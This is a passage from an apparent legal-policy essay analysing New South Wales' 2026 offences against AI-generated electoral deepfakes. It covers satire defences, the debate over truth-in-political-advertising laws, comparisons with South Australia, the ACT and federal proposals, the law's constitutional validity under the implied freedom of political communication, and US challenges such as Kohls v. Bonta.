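These safeguards do less to prevent a chilling effect. People who fear prosecution may decide not to publish something lawful, even though they would probably win in court. Section 189A bans a comedian's video, with a maximum penalty of six months in jail, and contains no exception for comedy. Section 190 predates the offences, and its application to them is uncertain. A party's lawyers can probably work this out, but a student posting on social media may just delete their video.

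One of the other models available to Parliament was the federal government's lapsed 2024 bill, under which a communication would not have been electoral matter if its dominant purpose was satirical, academic, educative or artistic. The federal deepfake rule was also limited to purportedly factual depictions of candidates that were inaccurate and misleading to a material extent. A satirist could therefore have argued on two separate grounds that the rule did not apply, without relying on a defence.

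In 2021, Ray had proposed another approach, an offence of publishing an altered image that contained a materially inaccurate or misleading statement about electoral matters. Publishers would have had a defence if their purpose was education, comedy or satire and they had identified the image as altered. Under Ray's scheme, the comedian could have published the shredder video with a clear label, but in NSW the comedian would have to rely on section 190 even with the label.

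One reasonable objection to a general satire defence is that anyone caught with a deceptive deepfake could claim it was a joke, and a prosecutor might struggle to prove otherwise. Ray's labelling condition largely answers this objection, because a person who wanted to deceive voters would not want to label the video. Somebody else could remove the label and circulate the clip, but then that person, not the maker, would lack the defence. The government could probably have accepted a defence for labelled satire without doing much harm to its stated aim of preventing misinformation.

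The opposition did not propose a defence for comedy or satire in general either. Fair comment would have protected satire only if it had a recognisable point and a factual basis.

NSW courts can consult ministers' speeches when the wording of an Act is ambiguous, so a satirist could cite Aitchison's assurance in support of a generous reading of section 190. But the courts cannot use a speech to add a defence that Parliament left out of the Act.

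### The committee that checked the bill for effects on rights

The Legislation Review Committee had already checked the bill's implications for personal rights in its *Legislation Review Digest* (2026), number 43, dated 24 March, the day before the Assembly debate. The committee has members from both houses and examines every bill for several kinds of problem, including undue trespass on personal rights and liberties. It does not recommend whether Parliament should pass a bill. When it finds an issue, it either refers the issue to Parliament, a step that calls for a response from the member in charge of the bill, or makes no further comment.

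The digest's summary lists two issues for the election bill, and neither concerns deepfakes. The first is the strict liability offence of failing to vote, under section 207. The bill specified that not knowing about the election was no defence. The second is that provisions on payments to parties and independent members for administrative costs would start on a date chosen by the government. The committee made no further comment on either issue, and it mentioned the new rules on AI material only when describing what the bill would do.

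Strict liability means that the prosecution does not have to prove fault, such as intention or knowledge. The question was at least as relevant to sections 189A and 189B, which mention neither. A court might presume that Parliament still meant to require some knowledge. The existing defence for people who could not reasonably have known about the breach suggests otherwise, because it would be largely unnecessary if the prosecution had to prove knowledge. By contrast, the deepfake offence introduced in the Canadian province of Manitoba in 2025 applies only to someone who knowingly distributes a deepfake, intending to affect the result or undermine confidence in the election.

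The committee accepted strict liability for failing to vote partly because the maximum penalty was a fine ($110). That reasoning would not have applied to the deepfake offences, since both carry up to six months in jail.

The summary for the election bill lists no free-expression issue either. Yet the committee's guide lists freedom of expression among the subjects it typically considers, and the committee raised the subject about another bill in the same digest. That bill extended a ban on displaying the symbols of terrorist organisations to those of other prohibited organisations. The committee wrote that it generally comments when legislation limits expression, and referred the matter to Parliament because the wider ban might restrict political views.

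The committee also treated the burden of proof differently in the two bills. The symbols bill made it an offence to disobey, without a reasonable excuse, a police direction to remove a symbol, punishable by up to three months in jail. The committee referred this to Parliament because the accused would have to show that they had an excuse. It did not raise the point about the deepfake offences, although they carry twice the maximum jail term and their defences apply only if the defendant "establishes" them.

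The committee more likely omitted free expression because nobody raised it than because members thought the deepfake offences restricted speech only slightly. When the committee identifies an issue and finds the safeguards adequate, it usually lists the issue and adds that it has no further comment. It was reporting on eight bills at once, and the offences were a small part of a very long one. It was also examining the original version of that bill, in which the labelling offence covered far more speech than it does now.

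The digest is weak evidence that the offences are compatible with free expression. The committee referred nothing in the election bill to Parliament, so Aitchison did not have to answer a free-expression concern from the committee. Instead, the opposition pressed the issue in the Assembly the next day.

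## The case that the law does not go far enough

Other critics think the offences cover too little. Jacqui Scruby, the independent state MP for Pittwater, said in The Australia Institute's *New push to outlaw lies in NSW politics ahead of next election* (2026) that NSW had limited deepfake abuse "but reform has not gone far enough". Scruby wants a truth in political advertising law like South Australia's, which applies to misleading advertisements whether or not anyone used AI to make them.

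### Deception without AI

A party that wants voters to believe, falsely, that its opponents plan to close a regional hospital can print the claim on a plain-text leaflet without breaking NSW electoral law, which does not require the claim to be true. It can also add an AI-generated picture of padlocked gates and stranded patients, provided the picture carries the label that section 189B requires. But if the opponents really had announced the closure, a residents' group that posted the same picture without a label during the regulated period might commit an offence, even though its claim was true. The group would have to rely on the older defences in section 190.

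Critics argue that the harm comes from deception, and that AI is only one way to produce it. In their view, a voter who changes sides because of a deceptive leaflet is harmed as much as one who does so because of a deepfake.

The Daily Aus' *The push to make it illegal to lie in political ads* describes a false claim about Labor's policies that spread through social media, radio advertisements and automated phone calls. Labor could not force anyone to correct it, because the advertisements were legal. Before the 2025 federal election, according to Monash University, an advertisement in the seat of Wannon showed Alex Dyson, a candidate who was not running for the Greens, tearing open his shirt to reveal a Greens logo. In a NSW campaign, a similar picture could be an offence if it were made with AI but would be lawful as a cheapfake, and voters could not tell which it was.

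There are reasons to treat fabricated footage differently from a false written statement. Most voters know that a leaflet contains a party's own assertions and may discount them, whereas they may take a video as evidence. It is also usually easier to establish whether the premier accepted a bag of cash on camera than whether a budget "cut" hospital funding. But these reasons apply to all convincing fabrications, including those made without AI. Parliament could have banned false depictions of real people, whatever the method, without requiring anyone to judge policy claims. Scruby and her allies asked for a much larger extension of the law than that.

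### The petition

Michelle Millner, a NSW resident, launched a petition for a truth law with the Australia Institute, a think tank, on 11 June 2026 (Pittwater Online News, 2026). Scruby sponsored it in Parliament. NSW is the only Australian jurisdiction where a petition can force a parliamentary debate, which takes 20,000 signatures. The petition had 31,537 signatures when it closed in early September, making it the fourth most popular electronic petition in the state's history. Its supporters in Parliament included the independents Alex Greenwich, Michael Regan, Joe McGirr and Phil Donato, and Kobi Shetty of the Greens.

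Bill Browne, who directs the institute's democracy and accountability program, made most of the public case. In The New Daily's *Voters want truth in political advertising. Will our politicians listen?* (2026), he argued that businesses have had to avoid misleading conduct for decades, but politicians have not applied the same rule to themselves. He said it would make sense for a NSW truth law to include a ban on deepfakes made without the subject's permission, as South Australia's law does. He did not want to replace the deepfake offences.

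The institute puts support for truth laws at 89% of NSW residents. Other national surveys found smaller majorities. *'Without these laws, our democracy is broken'* (George 2026) reports 70% support in an Australian Democracy Network poll, and a 2026 study cited by Roth and Gotsis found 81% in favour and only 5% opposed. These figures don't settle much, because few people would tell a pollster they favour misleading advertisements, and the disagreement is over who should decide which advertisements are misleading.

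Browne had new examples by the debate on 12 November 2026. *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026), published in The Point, lists AI-generated political advertisements from several other places. The institute, one of the petition's organisers, runs The Point. In Tasmania, the premier, Jeremy Rockliff, wrongly claimed that a public school was removing all references to Christmas from its end-of-year celebrations. Eric Abetz, a minister in his government, then published a deepfake of a sad child who had rehearsed the part of a shepherd before the nativity play was cancelled.

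The same material would have been lawful in a NSW campaign if Abetz had labelled it, because the child was not a real person. Voters would have learned from the label that the child was invented, but not whether the school had cancelled Christmas.

### The November debate

In the debate, Scruby called the arguments against a truth law a "bit of a cop-out", since two other Australian jurisdictions already had one, and said Parliament was "not being brave" by failing to act. Regan said it had never been easier to create and spread convincing political misinformation, and proposed that Parliament pass the law as a final act before the election.

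Jenny Aitchison, who had introduced the deepfake offences in March, replied for the government and accepted that there was a problem. The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026) reports her saying that opponents had used push polling (phone calls that pass off misleading questions as an opinion survey) against her in 2023. People "do not need a camera or a video" to distort the truth, she said. But she cited a 2024 parliamentary committee report that identified practical difficulties with truth laws. She said this did not mean "that we walk away", and pointed to the ban on AI-generated material that Parliament had passed earlier in the year.

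Aitchison's own example is a reason not to rely on that ban. A push poll by human callers involves no AI, so neither new offence applies. A truth law might not help much either, because a misleading question is not clearly a statement of fact, and a phone call is not clearly an advertisement.

Neither the government nor the Coalition opposition committed to legislate. Their positions matter because the crossbench cannot pass a bill in the Assembly alone. In June, Browne (2026) had argued in *When it comes to truth in political advertising* that Labor had the numbers to pass a truth law if it wanted one, and the Greens had offered to work with the government on it. But with the election four months away, the debate was one of Parliament's last chances to act. The deepfake offences will almost certainly operate in that election without a general truth law.

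### How truth laws work in South Australia and the ACT

South Australia's 1985 law prohibits an electoral advertisement that contains a statement "purporting to be a statement of fact" if the statement is inaccurate and misleading to a material extent (YourLifeChoices, *Zali Steggall says lies in political ads are legal. Is she correct?*). The Australian Capital Territory (ACT) copied the model in 2020. Browne credits Caroline Le Couteur, a Greens member, with bringing the change to a vote, and all the parties in the assembly voted for it.

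Each part of the test excludes some statements. "The treasurer doesn't care about patients" is an opinion, so the law doesn't cover it. "The treasurer closed 12 wards" is a statement of fact. If the true number is 11, the statement is inaccurate but probably not misleading to a material extent. If the treasurer closed 12 wards but opened 15 others, the statement may mislead people but is accurate, so it would probably be allowed unless a court considered the overall impression it gave.

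Claims about the future are harder to classify, because nobody can prove today that a party will not introduce a tax next year. But "Labor's policy is to introduce a death tax" is a claim about the present, and anyone can check it against what the party has announced. A careful campaign could instead write "You can't trust Labor not to tax your inheritance", an opinion that leaves voters with much the same fear.

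The process usually begins with a complaint, which the state's electoral commission investigates. Browne says the commission talks to both sides before acting. If it finds a breach, it can ask the advertiser to withdraw the advertisement and correct it. Only a court can enforce that request, and Browne regards this division of powers as an important protection for free speech.

The table compares how the two kinds of law would probably treat some of the material discussed so far if someone published it as an advertisement during the regulated period.

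| Material | NSW offences | South Australian truth test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaflet falsely claiming that opponents will close a hospital | Lawful | Probably a breach |
| The same false claim with a labelled AI picture | Lawful | Probably a breach |
| A true claim of closure with an unlabelled realistic AI picture | Labelling offence | Probably lawful |
| Realistic deepfake of the premier admitting to a bribe | Depiction offence, if speaking is an act | Likely a breach, if the video counts as a statement of fact |
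| Genuine footage slowed down, without AI, to make the premier sound drunk | Lawful | Uncertain, because the footage states nothing in words |

Truth in political advertising laws apply to statements, but a picture or video can mislead people without stating anything. The ANU Law Reform and Social Justice Research Hub told an ACT inquiry that deepfakes can circumvent truth provisions. The territory's 2024 election gives some support to this. The Canberra Liberals released an entirely AI-generated advertisement, including a deepfake of the chief minister, Andrew Barr, even though the truth law was already in force. South Australia added a separate deepfake offence that same year, after almost four decades with a truth law. A truth law is therefore better seen as an addition to a deepfake offence than as a substitute for one.

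### Whether the laws have worked

The main claim for the South Australian law is that it has changed what parties do before they publish anything. Mike Rann, a former Labor premier of the state, told the Susan McKinnon Foundation that when advertising agencies and strategists pitched to him, the Electoral Act was a constant consideration in discussions about wording, because an adverse finding from the commissioner was damaging (*Truth in Political Advertising report Interview Summaries*, 2024). Yee-Fui Ng, a legal academic, interviewed current and former politicians and, according to Browne's summary, found that campaigns in the state check their advertising more carefully than campaigns elsewhere.

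This is plausible evidence, but it comes largely from politicians describing their own conduct. Rann also said that parties "can no longer deliberately tell lies", which is more than the law's advocates usually claim. The institute concedes in *NSW's truth in politics petition is part of a long democratic tradition* (The Point, 2026) that truth laws "do not stop all lies and deception", but argues that they observably improve debate.

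Browne writes that only one piece of misleading advertising was identified during the ACT's 2024 election campaign, and that it was promptly addressed. The low number could mean that the law deterred parties from lying, that few people complained, or that most misleading advertisements fell outside the law's test. One campaign in a small territory is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

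Some people in the ACT want a stronger law. The ANU hub called the penalties "manifestly insufficient" to deter well-resourced and malicious actors, and proposed a harsher, tiered scale. A committee of the territory's parliament reviewed the election and made five recommendations, which covered truth in political advertising, AI, roadside signs and campaigning near polling places, according to the ACT Legislative Assembly's *Final report tabled*.

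### Objections and replies

Politicians often object to truth laws by asking how anyone could define truth. The NSW electoral committee has considered such laws twice since the 2023 election, and Browne notes that both times somebody invoked Pontius Pilate, the Roman governor who asked "What is truth?" Browne replies that Parliament makes its own witnesses swear to tell the truth and can fine or jail them for lying, and that courts decide disputed facts every day. This answers the philosophical objection well enough, but the practical difficulty is time. A court can spend months deciding whether a company misled its customers, while an electoral commission may have a few days to decide whether a slower rise in hospital spending counts as a cut.

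Electoral commissions have a more serious worry about having to judge whether campaign material is true. Jeff Pope, then acting head of the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), which runs federal elections, told a parliamentary hearing that its officials did not want to be "arbiters of truth". In AAP's *Let voters be the judge on election lies*, Pope called that role "the start of a spiral" in which people would see the commission as biased, and said voters were the best judges of campaign material. The risk is real because the same body counts the votes. If it had repeatedly ruled against a party during the campaign and that party lost, the party would find it easier to persuade its supporters that the count was unfair too.

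Supporters reply that South Australia's commission has done this work for 40 years and needs only a handful of staff. That is encouraging, but NSW has several times as many voters, and federal campaigns are larger again. Another reply is to give the job to a separate standards board, as Zali Steggall, an independent federal MP, has proposed. This would keep the people who judge advertisements apart from the people who count votes. Parties would probably accuse the board of bias instead, but that would do less damage to confidence in the election result.

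In NSW, the deepfake offences themselves also weaken the objection. Section 189A applies only if the real person did not do what the material shows, so the Electoral Commission has to form a view on this before it consents to a prosecution. If a video shows a minister accepting money in a private meeting, and the minister denies it, the commission already has to judge the truth of a political accusation. Such cases will be rarer than disputes over policy claims, but Parliament has accepted that the commission can make this kind of judgment.

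Parties could also misuse complaints. Because an adverse finding is damaging, as Rann remarked, a party might be tempted to complain about a fair advertisement just to announce that its opponent is under investigation. Even a failed complaint can take up the other campaign's time. The commission's practice of hearing both sides reduces the risk of a wrong finding, but it does not prevent headlines when the complaint is made. A commission could refuse to confirm investigations until it had finished them, but it could not stop the complainant from publicising them.

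A further problem is that many misleading messages may not be advertisements. The Point's *Perfectly legal to lie* (2026) reports that the Australian Ad Observatory studied the 2025 federal election and found that paid content made up only 3% of the ads participants received, and that advertisers preferred targeted, user-generated posts that are harder to track. Graeme Orr, a law professor, has said that a focus on paid advertising alone would be "a little bit insufficient" when campaigns spread memes. The NSW offences are broader, since they also cover private citizens' posts. Complaints are also unlikely about the short-lived "dark ads" that UTS (2025) describes, which campaigns show only to voters selected by political leaning.

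Truth laws also face the objection that they restrict political speech, though South Australia's has survived a challenge in court.

### Proposals in the federal parliament

The federal parliament has considered both kinds of law for several years without passing either. In June 2023 its electoral committee recommended a truth law modelled on South Australia's and administered by the AEC. The Australia Institute supported the proposal in *Truth in political ads, election reform welcome* (2023). The constitutional lawyer George Williams had told the inquiry that the lack of such a law was an "unhealthy gap", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Trust in the electoral system*.

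In its interim report of October 2024, a Senate committee on AI recommended that the government review possible responses to deepfakes, including a ban on political deepfakes during election periods, in time to legislate before the first election after 2025's. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, Pocock called for a ban on all generative AI content in election material before the 2025 election, followed by a review, and for a truth law as well. His ban would have gone much further than the NSW offences because it would have covered harmless and clearly labelled material. The Coalition's senators on the committee, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, opposed quick legislation of either kind. In SBS's *Why you could see deepfake ads*, they warned that with a rushed law "the cure will be worse than the disease".

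The government introduced its Electoral Communications Bill the next month. The bill would have covered both the false leaflet and the unlabelled picture in a federal campaign, but it lapsed.

Accounts differ on why the government gave up. In May 2025 Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said he would like to try again and blamed a lack of Coalition support. The Australia Institute (2025) called this disappointing, because the 2022 election had also returned a large pro-integrity crossbench. McKay reports in *MP Zali Stegall makes bid against political deepfakes and campaign disinformation* that the government abandoned a bill, almost certainly this one, after citing the AEC's concern for its reputation. Both reasons could have contributed, but a separate standards board would address only the AEC's concern.

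Pocock's 2025 My Face, My Rights Bill covers the unauthorised use of a person's face or voice, so it would not help voters who received a false leaflet or saw a misleading video that the politician in it had approved.

Steggall's bill, tabled on 22 June 2026, is closer to what the NSW petitioners want. Her standards board could order corrections, retractions or removal, and advertisers who broke the rules could face penalties of up to $300,000. Political advertising would have to follow a code of conduct, and AI-generated content would need a prominent label. The bill covers only material that carries an electoral authorisation, so it does not apply to politicians' speeches or people's opinions. McKay reports that parts of One Nation's "fire the liar" campaign, which used an AI-generated picture of Albanese gazing at the slogan on the Sydney Opera House, would probably have breached the bill.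 The likely breach was the missing label. Steggall said campaigners could still call the prime minister a liar if they presented it as an opinion or could support it with evidence.

Before the federal electoral committee held hearings in Adelaide in May 2026, its Labor chair, Jerome Laxale, praised South Australia's truth laws as a "notable example" in a statement from the Parliament of Australia (2026). But the committee's interim report left generative AI for further work, as The Southern Wire's *An assault on democracy according to inquiry* (2026) reported, and its final report is due in November.

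In October 2026 federal law still gave little protection to politicians depicted in deepfakes. Pope, by then the permanent commissioner, appeared before another parliamentary committee, where the independent MP Kate Chaney asked about deepfakes of the prime minister handing over a bag of cash or biting the head off a puppy. The Queenslander's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026) reports that the AEC had no power to contain either one. The AEC could act against misleading content only if it concerned casting a vote, such as a fake minister giving false instructions for filling in the ballot paper. Pope suggested that Parliament might require labels on deepfakes, but warned that a complete ban might breach the implied freedom of political communication.

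## Whether the offences are compatible with the Constitution

Pope's warning that a complete federal ban might breach the implied freedom also applies to the NSW depiction offence, because labelling the banned material does not make it lawful. The labelling offence is probably valid. The validity of the depiction offence is harder to predict, and much depends on how broadly a court reads the section 190 defence for material that was not intended, or not likely, to mislead.

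### Where the implied freedom comes from

The Australian Constitution contains no express right to free speech. But sections 7 and 24 require the people to directly choose the members of both houses of the federal parliament. In two cases in 1992, the High Court reasoned that voters cannot make a real choice unless they can discuss candidates and policies, so the Constitution must protect that discussion. In one of them, *Australian Capital Television v Commonwealth*, the Court struck down a federal ban on political advertising on radio and television during elections.

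In *Lange v Australian Broadcasting Corporation* (1997), the Court unanimously confirmed the freedom and explained that it limits what governments and parliaments can do but does not give anyone a personal right. A comedian therefore cannot claim damages if section 189A stops them from publishing a video, and a social media company that deletes the video does not breach the freedom. The comedian can still argue that the section is invalid, and a court would then consider how it affects political communication in general, not just how it affected the comedian.

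The federal Constitution binds state parliaments too. The freedom of political communication comes from federal elections, but it also protects talk about state ones. The High Court reasoned in *Unions NSW v New South Wales* (2013) that the two levels of politics overlap too much to separate. The same parties compete at both levels, and both governments pay for hospitals and schools, so a video about the premier's record on hospitals could easily affect a vote in the next federal election.

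### The High Court's test

The Court has refined the test from *Lange* several times, particularly in *McCloy v New South Wales* (2015) and *Brown v Tasmania* (2017). McNamara (2026), in *Money, It’s a Hit*, sets out the version that four of the seven judges applied in April 2026:

1. Does the law effectively burden communication about government or politics, in its terms, operation or effect?
2. Is the law's purpose legitimate, meaning compatible with the system of representative and responsible government that the Constitution prescribes?
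3. Is the law reasonably appropriate and adapted to advance that purpose in a manner compatible with that system?

A law that imposes no burden is valid. A law that does impose one needs a "yes" to both of the other questions.

Because "reasonably appropriate and adapted" is vague, the majority in *McCloy* divided the last question into three parts, an approach known as structured proportionality. The law must be suitable, meaning rationally connected to its purpose. It must be necessary, meaning that no obvious and compelling alternative would work equally well and restrict communication less. And it must be adequate in its balance, meaning that the importance of the purpose justifies the extent of the burden. Three judges in *Clubb v Edwards* (2019) said a law fails the balancing part only if its harm to the freedom manifestly outweighs its benefit.

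The High Court's judges no longer agree on this approach. *Babet v Commonwealth of Australia* (2025) concerned a party that had deregistered and could not register again before the next election. Four of the judges said in that case that structured proportionality was "by no means necessary in every case", according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 329* (2025). Justice Edelman applied it out of loyalty to precedent. A year later, in *Hopper v Victoria*, he wrote that it "should now be treated as dead", although he thought courts should keep the question about necessity in some form. So a court would probably look for a less restrictive alternative whichever method it used.

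The table lists the main Australian decisions that bear on the NSW offences.

| Case | Law in dispute | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Cameron v Becker* (1995) | South Australia's truth in political advertising law | Valid |
| *Unions NSW* (2013) | NSW ban on political donations except from enrolled individuals | Invalid |
| *McCloy* (2015) | NSW donation caps and ban on donations from property developers | Valid |
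| *Brown* (2017) | Tasmanian restrictions on protests at forestry sites | Invalid |
| *Unions NSW* (2019) | Lower NSW spending cap for campaigners other than parties and candidates | Invalid |
| *Clubb* (2019) | Restrictions on communication about abortion within 150 metres of clinics | Valid |
| *LibertyWorks* (2021) | Federal register of people who act for foreign principals | Valid |
| *Babet* (2025) | Bar on a deregistered party registering again before the next federal election | Valid |
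| *Hopper* (2026) | Victorian donation cap with an exception that favoured established parties | Invalid |

*Cameron v Becker* is the nearest precedent for punishing falsehoods in an election campaign, and it helps NSW. But the Supreme Court of South Australia decided the case two years before *Lange*, so it did not apply the modern test, and its ruling does not bind the High Court. The South Australian law also applied only to materially misleading statements, whereas section 189A has no such limit.

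### How much each offence restricts

Both offences clearly burden political communication, because they restrict electoral material and carry a possible prison term.

NSW would have to meet the test even for a ban on fabrications. In the 2021 article that Roth and Gotsis summarise, Ray suggested that the implied freedom may protect even false speech. That seems right, because a court that excluded false speech would have to decide what was true before it could consider whether Parliament had gone too far. Satire is also hard to classify as false, because its audience knows the scene is invented.

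Three judges in *Babet* found no burden, but their reasoning would not help NSW. They held that people are free to put a party's name on the ballot paper only because an Act allows it. By contrast, people were free to publish most political deepfakes in NSW until the 2026 Act removed that freedom.

The government can reasonably argue that the burden of the depiction offence is limited, because the offence is likely to apply for about 20 days in 2027 and critics of the premier can still make the same point in words, in a cartoon or with genuine footage. But during those days most people decide how to vote, and many vote early. A parody that depends on the premier's face and voice may also lose most of its effect as a written joke.

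The consent defence makes the burden uneven. Suppose the premier's party publishes an AI-generated video of the premier comforting flood victims, and an opponent publishes one of the premier driving past the victims. Both videos are labelled and show events that never happened. The premier will consent to the first video but not the second, so only the opponent breaches section 189A. In practice, the section gives politicians a veto over AI-generated criticism that shows their face, even though its wording does not distinguish between praise and criticism.

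The Victorian law's uneven burdens counted against it in *Hopper*, where established parties could draw on assets that new parties and independents could not build up. Justice Gleeson wrote there that such differences call for "close scrutiny". The comparison is limited because every candidate in NSW has the same control over their own likeness. But a premier probably gains more from that control than an unknown challenger, because campaigners have more reason to make hostile videos of a premier.

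The labelling offence restricts much less. A publisher can show any invented person, event or place as long as it adds a statement, and the rule is the same for supporters and critics. The burden is heaviest on very short material, such as a ten-second audio clip, because the spoken statement takes up part of its length.

### Whether the purposes are legitimate

A court would almost certainly accept that protecting voters from deception is a legitimate purpose. The implied freedom of political communication exists so that people can make an informed choice, and realistic fabrications interfere with that choice. The purpose of the labelling offence is especially easy to defend, because a label gives voters information and leaves them to judge the material.

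A challenger could argue that the purpose of section 189A is instead to protect politicians from unwanted depictions. Consent is a defence even for a deceptive video, which fits a law about control over a person's image. In *Hopper*, Justice Edelman inferred the purpose of the Victorian exception from what it did, and concluded that it was partly meant to stop other parties from building a similar fund.

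NSW could reply that protecting people's dignity is also a legitimate aim. In *Clubb*, the High Court accepted that protecting women's privacy and dignity outside abortion clinics was legitimate. A candidate shown doing something disgraceful in a realistic fake video has a comparable claim to protection. The argument is much weaker for a video that merely makes a minister look ridiculous, since shielding politicians from ridicule is hardly compatible with representative government.

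Most judges would probably accept the stated purpose. The joint judgment in *Hopper* accepted Victoria's anti-corruption purpose and put aside the claim that the law was meant to entrench the major parties, but still held that the law was not justified. A court could likewise accept that section 189A aims to prevent deception, and then question whether that purpose justifies banning so much material that deceives nobody.

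### Whether the offences are suitable

Both offences are rationally connected to protecting voters. Fewer people will see a fabricated confession if publishing it is a crime, and more people will recognise that a hospital scene is invented if it carries a label.

The offences do not cover cheapfakes, false leaflets or anything published before the writs are issued. A challenge on that ground would probably fail, because a parliament can deal with one part of a problem first. In *McCloy*, the High Court upheld a ban on donations from property developers, although other donors might also want favours from a government.

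### Whether labels alone would be enough

The labelling offence in section 189B is the obvious alternative to the depiction offence in section 189A. If Parliament had enacted only section 189B, an unlabelled realistic video of the premier taking a bribe would still be an offence. So the main effects of section 189A are to ban labelled deepfakes of real people and deepfakes that nobody would take as real, and to raise the maximum fines. It may also cover some alterations of genuine footage that do not amount to a "digitally created" person or event. NSW would have to justify these additions, since the labelling offence already covers the rest of what section 189A bans.

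The state has a respectable argument for banning labelled deepfakes too. Viewers may overlook a label, or remember the picture and forget that it was fake. Someone may also crop out the label and repost the video. That person would commit an offence, but by then the video might have reached thousands of voters, which a ban on the original would have prevented. The label also does little for the person depicted, who may have to spend the last week of a campaign denying something that never happened.

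The state would be expected to have evidence of how often labels fail. In its 2019 *Unions NSW* decision, the High Court struck down a cut in the spending cap for unions and other outside campaigners from $1.05 million to $500,000. NSW had a legitimate purpose, but could not show why the lower cap was needed to achieve it. The state would be in a similar position if it defended section 189A with only ministers' general remarks about deepfakes.

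The state's argument for banning obviously unreal deepfakes is much weaker. A photorealistic video of the premier riding a dragon does not mislead anyone, so banning it does not protect voters. A rule without a realism test is simpler to apply, because nobody has to argue about what viewers would believe, but Parliament evidently thought such a test workable, because it put one in section 189B. A challenger's best argument is probably that a ban on realistic depictions of real people would restrict less speech and be about as effective against deception.

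The best reply is that section 190 already has nearly the same effect. If a court reads it broadly, the dragon video is lawful and a prominently labelled deepfake may be too. The state would therefore want a broad reading of section 190 in a constitutional case, although a prosecutor might prefer a strict one in an ordinary trial. Section 190 still requires the satirist to establish a defence, whereas a narrower offence with a realism test would require the prosecution to prove that a reasonable person could take the video as real.

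A court could also uphold the section by reading it narrowly. Under the Interpretation Act 1987 (NSW), courts must interpret the state's Acts so that they do not exceed Parliament's power. In *Coleman v Power* (2004), several High Court judges gave a narrow meaning to a Queensland offence of using insulting words in public, partly because of the implied freedom. A court might similarly hold that a "simulated person" must be one whom viewers could mistake for the real person in real footage. That reading would strain the wording, given the contrast with section 189B.

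The necessity question is easier for the labelling offence itself. Public education and fact-checking would restrict less speech than a compulsory label, but neither lets viewers know, when they see a particular picture, that it is artificial. Requiring only a written statement on videos would be slightly less intrusive than requiring both written and spoken statements, as section 189B does, but it would not be as effective because it would not help blind voters or people listening without watching.

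### The offence that Ray proposed

Ray wrote five years before the NSW Act and concluded that deepfake laws could be compatible with the implied freedom of political communication if they were suitable, necessary and adequate in their balance. His proposed offence is worded much like the South Australian law in *Cameron v Becker*, but that law applies only to statements that are both materially inaccurate and materially misleading, while his would require only one or the other.

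The dragon video would fall outside this offence because it misleads no one, and a labelled parody would have a defence. A rival party that published a fake confession with a tiny label could still commit an offence, because it would have no educational or comic purpose. In this respect Ray's scheme is stricter than labelling alone, which helps with the state's concern that people miss or remove labels.

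Ray's scheme would help a challenge to section 189A only if it were an obvious alternative that worked as well. A court would not strike down the section just because the scheme is better. The scheme was certainly available to Parliament, as were the satire exception in the lapsed federal bill and the defence that the opposition proposed. It is less clear that the scheme would work as well, because a fabricated picture may contain no "statement", and proving that something was materially misleading takes longer than proving that an event did not happen. The state could argue that a three-week campaign needs the simpler rule.

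### The balance and the risk of prison

The depiction offence could have a large benefit if it prevented one convincing fake in the last days of a close election. A court would weigh that benefit against the satire, criticism and journalism that the offence might deter. The limited period, the exemption for cartoons and the need for the Electoral Commission's consent to a prosecution reduce this deterrent effect. The consent defence does little to reduce it for critics, for the reason given above.

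The possibility of six months in prison is a serious argument against the offences' validity. Courts rarely impose the maximum penalty for a first offence, but the threat adds to the chilling effect. In *Brown*, protesters often could not tell exactly where the Tasmanian law applied, and the High Court took into account that this could deter lawful protest. A student unsure whether a lifelike animation counts as a cartoon, or whether section 190 covers satire, has a similar problem. South Australia's similar offence carries only a fine, so NSW might struggle to explain why prison is needed.

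The prison term is also the hardest part of the labelling offence to justify, but that offence is much easier to obey. *LibertyWorks* is a helpful precedent for it. The federal law in that case required people who engaged in political communication on behalf of foreign principals to register, with criminal penalties for those who did not. The Court upheld the law by five to two as a way to tell the public who was behind a message, though the Victoria Law Foundation's *High Court split on implied freedom of political communication* treats the case as a sign that the debate is not settled. Labelling the material is arguably less of a burden than registering.

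The labelling offence would therefore very likely be upheld. The depiction offence is probably valid in its central case, a realistic fake that a campaign passes off as genuine. It is more open to challenge where it covers labelled or plainly unreal material. A court seems more likely to read section 189A narrowly or section 190 generously than to declare the whole offence invalid, but nobody can be confident of this because the judges disagree about the test.

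If a court did strike down the depiction offence, the labelling offence would probably remain. In *Hopper & Anor v State of Victoria* (2026), the High Court of Australia invalidated all of Part 12 of Victoria's Electoral Act over one unjustified time limit, because the donation cap, the exception and the public funding depended on each other. The NSW offences are largely independent. Section 189B uses a definition in section 189A, but a court could leave that definition in place.

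### Challenges to deepfake laws in the United States

Roth and Gotsis count 26 American states with political deepfake laws. Only Minnesota and Texas ban such deepfakes for a set period before an election, and the other 24 require disclosure. Courts have heard challenges to laws in California and Minnesota, and the results so far have been very different.

The California case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls posted a parody advertisement in which an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice described her as a "diversity hire". The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers represent Kohls, says in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that he had labelled the video as parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and signed two laws that September. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content that users reported, and AB 2839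 allowed anyone who received such content to sue the people who distributed it.

Judge John Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025. His ruling on AB 2655, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025), rested on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. That section is a US federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the ruling has little relevance to NSW.

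The US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on AB 2839 on free speech grounds in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them, but he held that the state had not chosen the least restrictive means. California could have limited the law to falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, allowed only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue, or relied on fact-checking, such as the notes that users add to posts on X. He also found the law unconstitutionally vague.

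Mendez struck down AB 2839 even though it allowed parody that carried a disclaimer. He wrote that the disclaimer would "kill the joke", according to Bloomberg Government's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). This objection has less force against section 189B, which applies only if a reasonable person would take the person, event or place to be real, so a lot of parody would need no label.

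California appealed in September 2025. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), filed on 11 March, presents only issues about AB 2655 and section 230. The institute's chronology ends with the briefs filed that day and lists no decision on the appeal.

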